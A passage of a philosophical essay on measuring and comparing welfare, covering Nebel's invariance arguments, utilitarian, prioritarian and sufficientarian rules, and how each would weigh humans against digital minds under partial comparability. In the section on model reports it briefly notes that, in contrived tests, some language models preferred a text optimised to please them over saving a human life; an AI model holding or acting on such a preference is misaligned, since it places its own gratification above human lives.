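*Ethics without numbers* goes further and removes the numbers. Even the utilitarian sum depends partly on notation. We could label each welfare level w with the number 2ʷ, so that x becomes (32, 16) and y becomes (2, 512). Utilitarians would then have to multiply instead of add, and y would still rank higher, with 1,024 to x's 512. They care about how amounts of welfare combine, whichever arithmetical operation represents it.

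In Nebel's framework, a rule ranks lists of welfare levels, and we describe what is measurable by stating how the levels are related. If only their order is meaningful, we say only that some levels are higher than others. This description contains no numbers with surplus information, so we don't need an invariance condition to remove it.

One of his examples is a rule that ranks options by the number of people above a special level and uses leximin to break ties. Suppose the special level is 6 in our usual numbers. Nobody is above it in x and one individual is in y, so y is better. If everyone's welfare rises by 10, everyone is above 6 in both options, so the options tie and leximin picks x. The rule therefore violates the invariance condition for level comparability, although it uses only the order of levels. It satisfies all the other axioms from which d'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin.

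Their theorem about utilitarianism is less persuasive for a different reason. The proof used anonymity to swap A's and B's numbers, but if we can compare only gains and losses, it makes no sense to give A the level that B had. We then have to restate anonymity as the principle that it makes no difference who gains or loses a given amount. Nebel proves that this principle and strong Pareto together imply utilitarianism without any invariance condition. But the principle is close to incremental equity, which critics of utilitarianism already reject.

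Nebel also quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who warned in 1990 that adopting a rule with a certain invariance property does not presuppose the matching view about what we can measure. For example, a utilitarian ranking stays the same when we shift the origin of each individual's scale, but utilitarians can still believe that some people are worse off than others and that we can often tell who they are. They deny only that being worse off affects the value of a gain.

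### The principle behind the conditions

The old conditions follow from one general principle, which Nebel calls Automorphism Invariance. An automorphism replaces each welfare level with another in a way that preserves every relation between levels. If only order matters, any increasing transformation that reaches every level is an automorphism. If ratios matter too, the only automorphisms are multiplications by a positive number. The principle requires a rule to give the same ranking before and after every such replacement, so the rule cannot refer to a level or amount that the relations do not identify.

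One argument for the principle is that we may only be able to tell how well off someone is by comparing their life with other lives. We could then never find out which of two sets of welfare levels people had if the relations between levels were the same in both. If the correct ranking depended on which set they had, we could not know the ranking. Nebel sees no reason to assume that we can always know the correct ranking, and points out that axioms such as strong Pareto would still settle some cases. We might also be confident that one option is better than another before we know everyone's level, and use that judgement as evidence about the levels.

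Another argument is that only ratios of welfare are real, so there is nothing more to find out. Some philosophers believe the same about mass, and conclude that doubling the mass of every object would change nothing. But the argument about mass relies on known physical laws, under which the doubling would be undetectable. In ethics, the laws are still in dispute, and if a sufficientarian rule is correct, doubling everyone's welfare can change which option is better.

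Nebel's framework in *Extensive measurement in social choice* gives no amount of welfare special status. A rule's only input is a comparison of lives, including lives formed by joining others together. These comparisons would not change if everyone were twice as well off, so the rule would have to return the same ranking. The invariance condition therefore follows from the other assumptions. A rule could define a threshold only by using a benchmark life, such as A's life in some third option, but independence prevents the ranking of two options from depending on a third. Nebel considers it an open question whether welfare can be measured in this way.

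### What would make an amount special?

Nebel allows that a special level could be a brute fact about which distributions are better, and need not correspond to anything else we can say about a life. We can describe the same Kolm–Pollak rule by the extra welfare that halves a person's weight or by the extra welfare that reduces it by a third, so the rule does not single out one amount. The median answers in Layard and Oparina's survey put the halving amount at roughly 8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is the same amount of welfare as about 80 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

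Nebel concedes that, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory without special amounts because it is simpler. His example of an ugly theory starts from purely ordinal welfare, picks a number for each welfare level of each individual, and adds up the numbers. Every level is special in that theory. A Kolm–Pollak rule adds only one constant, and physicists accept a gravitational constant because their best theory requires it.

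Atkinson rules also have one constant, γ, but it is a pure number. They rely on a special level, zero, but if we can join lives together, the relations between levels already identify zero as the level that adds nothing. Atkinson rules are therefore simpler. But when welfare can be negative, they fail, and every other prioritarian rule violates the ratio-scale condition. Prioritarians who want to cover lives below zero have no simpler option, so the added complexity seems acceptable for them. Utilitarians can reasonably count that complexity against prioritarianism.

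Some special amounts are also easier to explain than others. A sufficientarian can say that people at the threshold are free from deprivation. Gaining the amount that halves a life's weight brings no comparable change in that life, so we can estimate this amount only from moral judgements about who should benefit. Those judgements vary a good deal, even among respondents to the same survey.

### Finding the amount in each life

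Nebel's argument removes the need for a natural unit, but anyone who applies the rule still has to compare the rule's special amount with the gains and losses at stake. In our example, a Kolm–Pollak rule favours x if the halving amount is below about 10.8 units, and y if it is above. That threshold is about 2.7 times A's loss of 4 units, and the ratio would be the same in any other unit.

This is easy with trees, because a year is equally long for Ann and for Bob. A minimum life expectancy of 25 years is just as easy to apply to different people. Welfare has no such common unit. Suppose we have built A's and B's scales separately and know only that 0 marks the same level on both. If the halving amount is 8 points on each scale, x is better (−1.356 against −1.376 for y). If it is 8 points on A's scale but 4 on B's, then each of B's points is worth twice as much as each of A's, and y is better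 (−1.127 against −1.148 for x). We cannot determine which case holds just by stating λ as an amount of welfare.

A threshold presents the same difficulty. Once we have found it on A's scale, we still have to locate it on B's.

One could instead choose a special amount for each individual, without claiming that these amounts are equal. Nebel describes a rule that divides each individual's gain or loss by that individual's amount and adds up the results. If A loses 4 in moving from x to y, and A's amount is 4, the loss counts as 1. B's gain of 5 counts as 1.25 if B's amount is 4, so the rule favours y. If B's amount is 10, the gain counts as 0.5 and the rule favours x. The rule avoids dictatorship, and Nebel stresses that it does not compare A's welfare with B's.

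That describes the formula correctly, but the amounts now serve as an exchange rate and need a justification. If A's amount and B's count equally because they are equally large, we are comparing A's welfare with B's after all. Otherwise the choice needs another defence, such as the appeal to fairness that supporters of relative utilitarianism make.

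## What would each rule demand of comparisons between humans and digital minds?

Suppose that A is a human and B is a digital mind, a mind that runs on computer hardware. Researchers disagree about whether any such mind has welfare yet, but assume that B does. The move from x = (5, 4) to y = (1, 9) then lowers the human's welfare by 4 units and raises the digital mind's by 5. The algebra is the same as for two humans, but it is much harder to find out whether the numbers are right. The table lists what we would have to find out for each rule.

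| Rule | Question about A and B |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | How many human units is one digital unit worth? |
| Leximin | Is B in x better or worse off than A in y? |
| Prioritarianism (Atkinson) | How far is each of them from a neutral life, in a common unit? |
| Prioritarianism (Kolm–Pollak) | How do their levels differ, compared with the amount of welfare that halves an individual's weight? |
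| Sufficientarianism (counting) | What is enough for A, and what is enough for B? |
| Sufficientarianism (total shortfall) | The same, and how many human units is one digital unit of shortfall worth? |

### How much error can each verdict survive?

We could be wrong about B in two ways. We might have the zero right but the unit wrong, so that each of B's units is worth k human units instead of 1. Or all of B's levels might be s lower than we assumed. The table shows when each mistake changes the verdict. Both sufficientarian rules use a threshold of 4.

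| Rule | Verdict if the numbers are right | If B's unit is worth k | If B's levels are s lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | y | x if k is below 0.8 | Always y |
| Sum of square roots | x | y if k is above 1.53 | y if s is above 2.03 |
| Product | x | Always x | y if s is above 2.75 |
| Kolm–Pollak, λ = 1 | x | Always x | y if s is above 2.99 |
| Leximin | x | y if k is below 0.25 | y if s is 3 or more |
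| Counting | x | Tie if k is at least 0.44 but below 1 | Tie for any s up to 5 |
| Total shortfall | x | Always x | y if s is above 3 |

For the square-root rule, x scores √5 + 2√k and y scores 1 + 3√k. The scores are equal when √k is √5 − 1, or about 1.24, which makes k about 1.53. (The square-root and product rules stop applying when s exceeds 4, because B then has negative welfare in x.)

The utilitarian verdict changes if we have overrated B's unit, and the square-root verdict changes if we have underrated it. Both rules choose x when k is below 0.8 and y when k is above 1.53, so they disagree only between those values. If we cannot tell whether a digital unit is worth a tenth of a human unit or ten times as much, our ignorance about k matters more to this decision than which of the two rules we use.

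Counting has no margin for error here because B is exactly at the threshold in x. Shifting B's levels down by up to 5 leaves one individual with enough in each option, so x no longer wins. After a larger shift, B has enough in neither option and x wins again.

The zero that the square-root rule relies on is uncertain even for humans. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates of the point on a 0–10 scale at which life is neither good nor bad. The estimates range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. They differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. If our numbers were ratings on such a scale, all but the lowest estimate would give A negative welfare in y, and the square-root rule would not apply. Dupret and Plant also show that the zero matters when we extend a life. Thirty more years at a level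 of 7 are worth 60 points if the neutral point is 5, but 150 if it is 2. We would face the same problem in deciding how much it is worth to keep a digital mind running.

### Comparing minds made of different materials

Fischer and Sebo (2024), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, ask whether we can compare the welfare of minds with different substrates, such as carbon-based animals and silicon-based machines. Two of the difficulties also arise when we compare humans with other animals. We have to choose a theory of welfare and work out how the range from one subject's worst state to its best compares with another's.

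Fischer and Sebo illustrate the second difficulty with an elephant whose welfare can vary from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant whose welfare can vary from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10 per cent as badly off as it can be, its welfare is −0.09. If the ant is 50 per cent as badly off as it can be, its welfare is −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off.

This model gives both animals the same zero. For a utilitarian with a fixed population, only the hundredfold difference between the ranges matters. But which animal is worse off depends on the zero. If the ant's neutral state were at −0.1 on the elephant's scale, the ant would be at −0.1045 and therefore worse off than the elephant. Someone who identifies welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain has a reason to accept a shared zero, since feeling neither pleasure nor pain seems equally neutral for any mind. A shared zero is harder to defend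 if welfare consists in satisfied preferences, or in flourishing as a member of one's kind.

To estimate the ranges, we need an observable proxy for the intensity of experience. Fischer and Sebo use information processing as an example, without endorsing it. A proxy like this might work across species because animals' welfare states have broadly similar structures, functions and origins. A digital mind's states may differ in all three respects, so we could not assume that a given amount of processing goes with the same amount of pleasure or pain. Fischer and Sebo call this a lack of common denominators.

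They still give four reasons for hope. One is that people have doubted that we can compare welfare, first between humans and then between species, and each time researchers developed methods good enough for some purposes. This is encouraging, but nobody has been able to check those methods against the true values, and a method can be useful without being accurate enough for a choice like the one between x and y, where an error of 20 per cent reverses the utilitarian verdict.

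Another reason is that we do not always need precise comparisons. Sometimes it may be enough to know whether a state is good or bad, without knowing how good or bad. Leximin can use such information. If B's life is bad in x, A's life is good in y, and their welfare scales share a zero, then B in x is worse off than A in y, and leximin chooses y. This is not enough for utilitarianism, because we cannot tell from the signs whether B gains more than A loses.

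Fischer and Sebo also point out that some theories of welfare rely on things we can observe more easily than experience, such as whether a mind achieves its goals. That would help us measure B's welfare, but not necessarily compare it with A's. Hausman raised the same problem for two humans in his argument about preferences.

The remaining reason is that digital minds, unlike ants, may be able to tell us about their experiences. Fischer and Sebo accept that it is reasonable to doubt such testimony now, but they think we may have some reason to trust it later. They also acknowledge that digital experiences might be of a different type from ours, which would make it impossible even in principle to compare their intensity with that of our own. They conclude only that the problem may be solvable, and that so much depends on it that we should try to solve it even if we are unlikely to succeed.

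### What a model's reports could tell us

Researchers have begun to collect such reports from language models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) asked models which of two interactions had made them happier, fitted a utility scale to the answers, and located a zero point between good and bad interactions. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30 on this scale, formatting data scores +0.50, and a user's attempt to make the model break its rules scores −1.63.

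It is doubtful that these scores measure pleasure and pain. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that the evidence does not distinguish pleasure and pain from preferences, judgements of value or role-play. For example, the models were more likely to end conversations that had low scores. But a model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might end conversations containing them, and report that they made it sad, without feeling anything. Williams adds that no one tested whether models try to change their own internal states, as a person with a headache does by taking a painkiller.

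Even if the scores did measure welfare, they would give each model only its own zero and unit. That would be enough for a counting rule with its threshold at zero. The Center for AI Safety compares models in a similar way, by the share of interactions that are not confidently negative. It would also be enough for the product rule if every score were positive. Utilitarianism would still need a conversion rate between the scales, because nothing links a score of 2.30 on a model's scale to any amount of human welfare.

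A model's own choices do not provide the exchange rate either. In contrived tests, some models preferred a text optimised to please them over saving a human life. These preferences show how the models rank the two options, but do not establish that the text benefits a model more than survival benefits the human.

Better tests could make a model's own scale more credible. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines verbal reports with behavioural tests, and checks whether a model answers a well-being questionnaire consistently when its questions are reworded without changing their meaning. Consistent answers would be evidence that there is something stable to measure, but we would still have to connect the model's scale to a human one.

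### Minds that gain more from the same resources

We would often have to divide resources between humans and digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways digital minds could come to have superhuman claims on resources. Such minds might cost less to keep alive, think thousands of times faster, enjoy pleasures that never fade, or have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a red button at least once.

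Some of these advantages are easier to compare with human welfare than others. A digital copy of a human mind that runs a thousand times faster lives through about a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. We can compare its subjective time with a human's without first comparing how intense their experiences are. Preference strength is much harder to compare because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure the strength of a preference only against the same individual's other preferences. Rules that give every individual's preferences equal weight, as relative utilitarianism does, mostly prevent anyone from being a super-beneficiary through strong preferences. But such rules might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

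To see how the four kinds of rule treat a super-beneficiary, suppose that an income of m gives A a welfare of √m and B a welfare of 10√m. Under an additive rule, the best division is where a little more income would add the same value whether it went to A or B. Under an Atkinson rule, the ratio of B's share to A's is then 10 to the power 2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Utilitarianism is the case where γ is 0.

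| Rule | Human's share of income | Digital mind's share |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Atkinson, γ = 0.5 | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Atkinson, γ = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Atkinson, γ = 2 | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Leximin | 99.0% | 1.0% |

A prioritarian would therefore give the human more than half of the income only if γ is above 1. With the γ of 0.48 that Layard and Oparina estimated from their UK survey, the human would get about a sixth. A sufficientarian who minimises total shortfall would follow the utilitarian division if the threshold were out of reach for both. If the digital mind instead got a tenth as much welfare from any income as the human does, the two columns of the table would swap. So the factor of 10, which is a comparison between the two kinds of mind, matters as much as the choice of rule.

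Shulman and Bostrom think that a compromise could avoid most of the conflict. If humans received 0.01 per cent of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest, a total utilitarian would consider the outcome about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so much richer. Each side can judge the compromise on its own scale, so neither needs an exchange rate between the two scales. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom give no explicit argument for the 90 per cent figure. The figure presumably depends on the assumption that extra wealth does little for people who already have a very high standard of living.

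### Could one mind feel a thousand times more than another?

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that digital minds could feel pleasures far more intense than any human can. The forum post's author doubts this, thinking that one of the best ways to explain comparisons of intensity implies that the maximum intensity of pleasure, and of pain, is the same in every mind that can feel it. Everyone's scale would then have the same top and bottom.

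A commenter replied that one mind's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its peak pleasure, and another's 40 times. If we set each mind's worst suffering at −1 and its neutral state at 0, their peaks are at 0.05 and 0.025, so we cannot also match their best states. The author conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

The commenter suggested a different method, which starts from two identical brains and changes one step by step. If the only change is to make some pain-causing neurons less sensitive, the changed brain probably feels less pain from the same injury. One could apply this method to a digital copy of a human brain. It would help with leximin, but a utilitarian could not use it to measure how much less the pain is. If some changes increase the pain while others reduce it, we may not even know which brain feels more pain. The method also gets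 harder to use the less a digital mind resembles a human brain.

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and forecasters. One question was what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was 0.

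Sceptical participants mentioned technical barriers and the lack of a commercial reason to build such minds. They also thought that welfare might grow more slowly than computing power. Others saw no upper limit on digital welfare and argued that even a few such minds could account for most of the total. Some participants doubted that the ratio of 1,000 to 1 is meaningful, so a low answer may reflect that doubt rather than a forecast. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

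Participants expected the number of digital minds to matter sooner. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. A mind could also be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense because it is cheap to run, even if its capacity for welfare is not unusual.

### Do priority and sufficiency protect humans?

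Rules that give priority to the worse off, or guarantee a minimum, protect whoever is worse off or below the threshold, which need not be the humans. They would therefore not necessarily prevent humans from being sacrificed to super-beneficiaries, as some people fear utilitarianism would allow. The philosopher Dustin Crummett argues similarly that if humans and animals have equal moral status, both prioritarianism and sufficientarianism heavily favour animals, because a mouse's welfare is far below what would be enough for a human. Digital minds that companies design for tedious work, and delete when a better version appears, might be as badly off, but we would have to compare their welfare with ours to know.

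The problem gets worse if digital minds can be copied cheaply. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that goes equally to humans and digital minds. Suppose the budget is 1,000, a human needs 10 to survive and a digital mind needs 0.1. Fifty humans alone would get 20 each. If 950 digital minds join them, everyone gets 1, which is only a tenth of what a human needs, even though it is ten times what a digital mind needs.

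The forum post replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people consider that unfair to everyone else. In the example, paying each individual what they need would cost 500 for the humans and 95 for the digital minds, which the budget covers. But if copying raises the number of digital minds to 10,000, their needs would cost 1,000, and the total of 1,500 would exceed the budget.

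A counting rule with its threshold at subsistence would then spend the whole budget on the digital minds. That would give 10,000 individuals enough, whereas supporting the humans first would leave money for only 5,000 digital minds, for a total of 5,050 individuals. Every individual counts equally, and the humans get nothing because they are expensive to support. If the humans were already above the threshold, they would fare no better under a rule that gives absolute priority to those below it. They could keep nothing above the threshold as long as it could help a digital mind below it.

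Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, and compare them to the limits that societies would probably impose if humans could have a baby every few minutes. The post also objects that they list fast reproduction among the ways for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries, even though the number of digital minds doesn't affect how efficiently each one turns resources into welfare. This distinction matters for choosing a rule. Under leximin, neither a single mind with enormous gains nor a billion minds with ordinary gains can outweigh a worse-off human. Under counting, the size of a gain above the threshold is irrelevant, and the result depends only on the number of minds.

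We may not know how many digital minds there are. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) suggests there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. This count includes systems that seem to have traits such as goals, personality and intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. One model on one group of chips might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people, and Shiller counts these friends separately, based on their relationships with users.

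How we count minds affects some rules more than others. Suppose a system has a total welfare of 9, and we don't know whether it belongs to one mind at 9 or three minds at 3. The utilitarian total is the same either way. A prioritarian sum of square roots is 3 for one mind and 5.2 for three. With a sufficientarian threshold of 4, the single mind has enough, but none of the three do. We also need to know what counts as an individual before we can apply anonymity, which requires treating individuals alike.

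### A separate threshold for each kind of mind

A sufficientarian might give each kind of mind its own threshold, to avoid asking whether a human and a digital mind are equally well off. Kyllönen's *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* proposes something similar for animals, with a threshold for each species based on what it is for a member of that species to flourish. With separate thresholds, we could ask whether the human has enough for a human and whether the digital mind has enough for a mind of its kind, and then count how many have enough.

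Formally, this works, because counting uses nothing about A's and B's scales except their thresholds. But the verdict depends on where we put them.

| Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Who has enough in x | Who has enough in y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | A and B | B | x |
| 4 | 5 | A | B | Tie |
| 6 | 5 | Nobody | B | y |
| 1 | 5 | A | A and B | y |

The counting rule gives equal importance to bringing a human to the human threshold and bringing a digital mind to the digital one. As with the separate amounts in Nebel's rule, we must either assume that both thresholds mark the same level of welfare, which is itself a comparison between the two kinds of mind, or defend the rule on ethical grounds. One could argue that every individual has an equal claim to flourish in its own way. Someone who thinks that a flourishing human life contains far more value than the flourishing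 of a very simple program will reject this argument.

Separate thresholds also help less with rules that add up shortfalls, because those rules still need an exchange rate between A's units and B's. We could express each shortfall as a fraction of the distance from a neutral life to the threshold, much as Blackorby and colleagues use two norms to fix a scale. That removes the units, but it assumes that the whole distance is equally important for A and B.

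It is also unclear where one kind ends and another begins. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If B is an exact digital copy of a human mind with the same experiences, it is hard to see how B could have a different threshold just because it runs on silicon. The principle does not settle whether B has experiences. As the forum post points out, someone who believes that consciousness requires biological neurons can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. But most digital minds might differ from humans, and from each other, much more than an exact copy would, so each design could count as its own kind.

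Evolution has settled what a flourishing life involves for animals, and nobody can change it to fit the resources available. What a digital mind needs to flourish depends on its designers. A company could build minds that flourish as soon as someone presses a red button, and then report that all of them have enough. It could also build minds that need vast resources to flourish, and claim those resources on their behalf.

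## What can be decided when comparisons are only partly possible?

We may be unable to say exactly how many human units of welfare one digital unit is worth and still be sure that it is not worth a million. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which welfare is either fully comparable between individuals or not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements need something in between, so he developed a continuum of assumptions from one extreme to the other.

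In his Nobel lecture, Sen gives the example of the emperor Nero. We can easily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we cannot match his welfare scale exactly with theirs. Suppose that Nero gained 100 units and 500,000 other Romans lost 10 each. The fire increased total welfare only if one of Nero's units was worth more than 50,000 of theirs, and we can rule that out without knowing the exact rate of exchange between them.

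### A range of exchange rates

Under partial comparability, a utilitarian considers a range of exchange rates and ranks one option above another only if it has the larger total at every rate in the range. Let k be the number of A's units that one of B's units is worth. As before, y = (1, 9) has a larger total than x = (5, 4) only if k is above 0.8. If k ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, x has the larger total at every rate, so it ranks above y. If k ranges from 0.5 to 2, x has the larger total at some rates and y at others, so the utilitarian ranks neither above the other.

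The table shows how the ranking grows as the range narrows. It considers changes in which A loses 1 unit and B gains something. (In the move from x to y, B gains 1.25 for each unit that A loses.)

| Range for k | The change is better if B gains more than | The change is worse if B gains less than | Verdict on x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive number | No gain is enough | Only if B gains nothing | None |
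| 0.1 to 10 | 10 | 0.1 | None |
| 0.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.91 | y |
| Exactly 1 | 1 | 1 | y |

In the first row, an option wins at every rate only if it leaves nobody worse off, so the ranking adds nothing to strong Pareto. The last row is ordinary utilitarianism. Narrowing the range of rates can add verdicts but never reverse one, because an option that wins at every rate in a range also wins at every rate in any narrower range within it.

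For larger groups, the range becomes a set of possible weights for everyone's welfare, as *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) summarises the model. The verdict can depend on which combinations of weights are in the set. Suppose that B and C are digital minds of the same design, so their units are equally large, but each unit could be worth anything from 0.5 to 2 human units. If B loses 1 unit and C gains 2, the total rises whatever the rate. But if we record only a separate range for each of them, we have to allow for B's unit being worth 2 human units and C's being worth 0.5. The loss is then 2 and the gain is 1, so we can no longer tell whether the total rises.

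Unranked options are not equally good. With k between 0.5 and 2, neither x nor y is better. If we raise A's welfare in x from 5 to 5.1, the new option is better than x but still unranked against y, because y is better only if k is above 0.82, which is within that range. Had x and y been equally good, the new option would also have been better than y. Someone who treats unranked options as interchangeable could swap (5.1, 4) for y, and then y for x, and end up with an option that is worse for A and no better for B.

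The same method works when people disagree about how much priority to give the worse off. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue that requiring a complete ranking is often too demanding in practice, such as in pandemic response or global environmental policy. They study rankings based on a set of concave functions instead of a single one. In our example, an Atkinson rule ranks x above y whenever γ is above about 0.26, so people who agree only that γ lies between 0.3 and 2 can still agree on x. If we allow every concave function, we can't rank x and y, because a nearly linear function ranks y above x.

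### Uncertain levels and thresholds

Leximin depends on who is worse off than whom, so we have to consider a range of levels instead of a range of units. In our example, it favours x unless B's levels are at least 3 lower than we assumed. If they could be anywhere from 2 lower to 2 higher, leximin favours x across the whole range. If they could be anywhere from 1 to 4 lower, it favours x in only part of the range, so there is no verdict.

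Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives a general rule for the worst off. One option is at least as good as another if, for everyone in the first, we can find someone in the second who is definitely no better off. If the zeros of A's and B's scales differ by at most 2, A in y, at 1, is definitely worse off than A in x, at 5, and than B in x, at 4. So x is better. If we can compare everyone's level with everyone else's, the rule becomes maximin. (Another of his papers, Pivato (2010), in *Aggregation of incomplete ordinal preferences with approximate interpersonal comparisons*, characterises an approximate leximin as well.)

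Even rough comparisons can rule out many options. Suppose A and B can divide 10 units of welfare between them in any way. Strong Pareto rules out none of the divisions that use all 10 units, while maximin with exact comparisons leaves only (5, 5). If the two zeros may differ by up to 3, Pivato's rule leaves the divisions in which the two numbers differ by no more than 3, so A gets between 3.5 and 6.5.

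Some verdicts do not depend on a choice between utilitarianism and leximin. Pivato adapts an example from John Harsanyi in which someone has a spare ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde longs to go, while Jack only wants to avoid a dull evening at home. Suppose we know the order of four welfare levels, from lowest to highest: Isolde without the ticket, Jack without it, Jack with it, Isolde with it. If Isolde gets the ticket, the better-off position and the worse-off position are both higher than if Jack gets it. Any rule that satisfies Pareto and anonymity must then favour giving it to Isolde, even if we have no units of welfare. But this method may not support a small sacrifice by a wealthy 51 per cent that brings a fortune to a destitute 49 per cent, because it requires matching each loser with a different winner.

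A sufficientarian may know only that the threshold lies within a certain range. Suppose it is the same for A and B and lies between 3 and 6. Total shortfall is then smaller in x than in y wherever the threshold falls in that range. Counting the people below the threshold does not settle the ranking, because fewer fall below it in x at the low end of the range and fewer in y at the high end.

Separate thresholds can make ranking easier. If A's threshold is 4 and B's is unknown, counting the people who have enough still never ranks y above x. A has enough in x but not in y, and B can at most cancel this out by having enough in y but not in x. We need B's threshold only to find out whether x is better than y or equally good.

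### Similar and dissimilar minds

These methods are useful only if we know how wide the ranges should be. One proposal is that comparisons become vaguer the more two minds differ. Comparisons are clearest between functional duplicates, such as two copies of one digital mind. If a mind's functioning determines its welfare, we can find the state of the second copy that corresponds to the first copy's state, and then compare it with the second copy's actual state, so that both states belong to a single mind.

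We can then change one copy step by step, as in the method described earlier for comparing brains. If we make the copy slightly less sensitive to pain, an injury probably hurts it less than the same injury would hurt the original, but more than a slightly milder injury would. This gives close bounds on the difference, but not an exact figure. Further changes usually widen the bounds. If one change makes a pain between 1 and 2 units worse, and another makes it between 1 and 3 units milder, the combined effect could be anything from 2 units milder to 1 unit worse. A human and a digital mind might be so many changes apart that the bounds are very wide, or that there are none.

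Pivato's 2010 paper includes a simple model of this kind, with the same zero for everyone and a limit on how much units can differ that grows with the "psychological distance" between two minds. If each step of distance doubles the limit, B's unit is worth one of A's at distance 0, between 0.5 and 2 at distance 1, and between about a thousandth and a thousand at distance 10. In our example, utilitarianism gives a verdict only up to a distance of about 0.32, but leximin favours x up to a distance of 2. Leximin reaches a verdict over a wider range because the model gives everyone the same zero. The model takes the distances as given, and it is unclear how to measure them between a human and a digital mind, or whether a difference in material should count at all.

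Another approach starts from comparisons that people already make. As Pivato points out, people say that they became happier after leaving a job, and they choose between futures that would change their personalities. In doing so, they compare somewhat different minds, even though each is their own past or future self. If everyone can compare minds similar to their own, we might be able to link these comparisons in a chain to compare very different minds.

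Such chains can lead to contradictions. Pivato imagines four types of mind in a ring, numbered 0 to 3, where each type can compare itself only with its two neighbours. Everyone thinks that the next type round the ring is better off even when its welfare score is one point lower. So type 0 at 9 is worse off than type 1 at 8, which is worse off than type 2 at 7, which is worse off than type 3 at 6, which is worse off than type 0 at 5. It follows that type 0 is worse off at 9 than at 5, which is absurd. Checking neighbours against each other would not have revealed the mistake, because the local comparisons agree wherever they overlap.

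Pivato proves that this cannot happen if the local comparisons fit together in a suitable way and the space of minds has no holes, meaning that one can shrink any closed loop of small steps to a point. It is hard to say whether actual and possible minds form such a space. A chain from humans to digital minds would also need intermediate minds that someone can compare, such as partly altered copies of human brains.

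A panel of observers could also supply the range, if we accept only the comparisons they all agree on. Pivato notes that accepting the view of a majority, or even two thirds, could produce cycles. Requiring unanimity avoids cycles, but one eccentric member can then leave many comparisons undecided.

### Is the comparison unknown, or is there nothing to know?

Pivato distinguishes two reasons why a comparison might be missing. Either there is a fact about who is better off, but we do not know it and perhaps never could, or there is no such fact. He illustrates the difference with the order of two distant events. In classical physics, one happened first or they happened together, even if our clocks are too inaccurate for us to tell. In special relativity, if the events are too far apart for light to have travelled from either to the other, there is no absolute fact about their order.

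Some people hold that welfare comparisons between very different minds are always possible, though more uncertain. One argument for this starts from duplicate minds, whose welfare is exactly comparable. If each small change to a mind alters its welfare by a definite amount, then the amounts along a chain of changes from one mind to a very different one add up to a definite difference, however badly we estimate it. But someone who thinks that welfare is vague will deny that every small change has an exact effect. The argument also assumes that different chains between the same two minds give the same total, and this assumption fails in Pivato's ring.

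The answer may depend on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, and pleasure has a real intensity, one person's pleasure could be greater than another's even though no test reveals it. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, it is harder to see what would make one person's welfare greater than another's, as Hausman argued.

Sen's method works in both cases, but the lack of a verdict means something different in each. If k has a true value somewhere between 0.5 and 2, either one of x and y is better or they are equally good. Research might narrow the range, and until then it makes sense to ask how likely each value is. Roberts makes a similar point about social choice in general: information that is meaningful but unavailable can be estimated, which allows the use of richer rules. If k has no true value, there is nothing to estimate, so the lack of a verdict is final and it makes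 no sense to ask how likely k is to equal 1.

### Why averaging is unsafe

Suppose that k does have a true value, and that B's unit is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 10 of A's. Sen's method does not rank x and y, because x is better at the lower rate and y at the higher one. We could average over the two cases, as we would with other risks. The table shows A's loss and B's gain in the move from x to y, first in A's units and then in B's.

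| | If B's unit is worth 0.1 of A's | If B's unit is worth 10 of A's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss, in A's units | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B's gain, in A's units | 0.5 | 50 | 25.25 |
| A's loss, in B's units | 40 | 0.4 | 20.2 |
| B's gain, in B's units | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Option y is better by 25.25 to 4 in A's units, but x is better by 20.2 to 5 in B's units. Within each case, the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking, since x wins in both units in the first case and y wins in both in the second. The conflict comes from averaging across the cases, because on average one of B's units is worth 5.05 of A's, and one of A's units is also worth 5.05 of B's.

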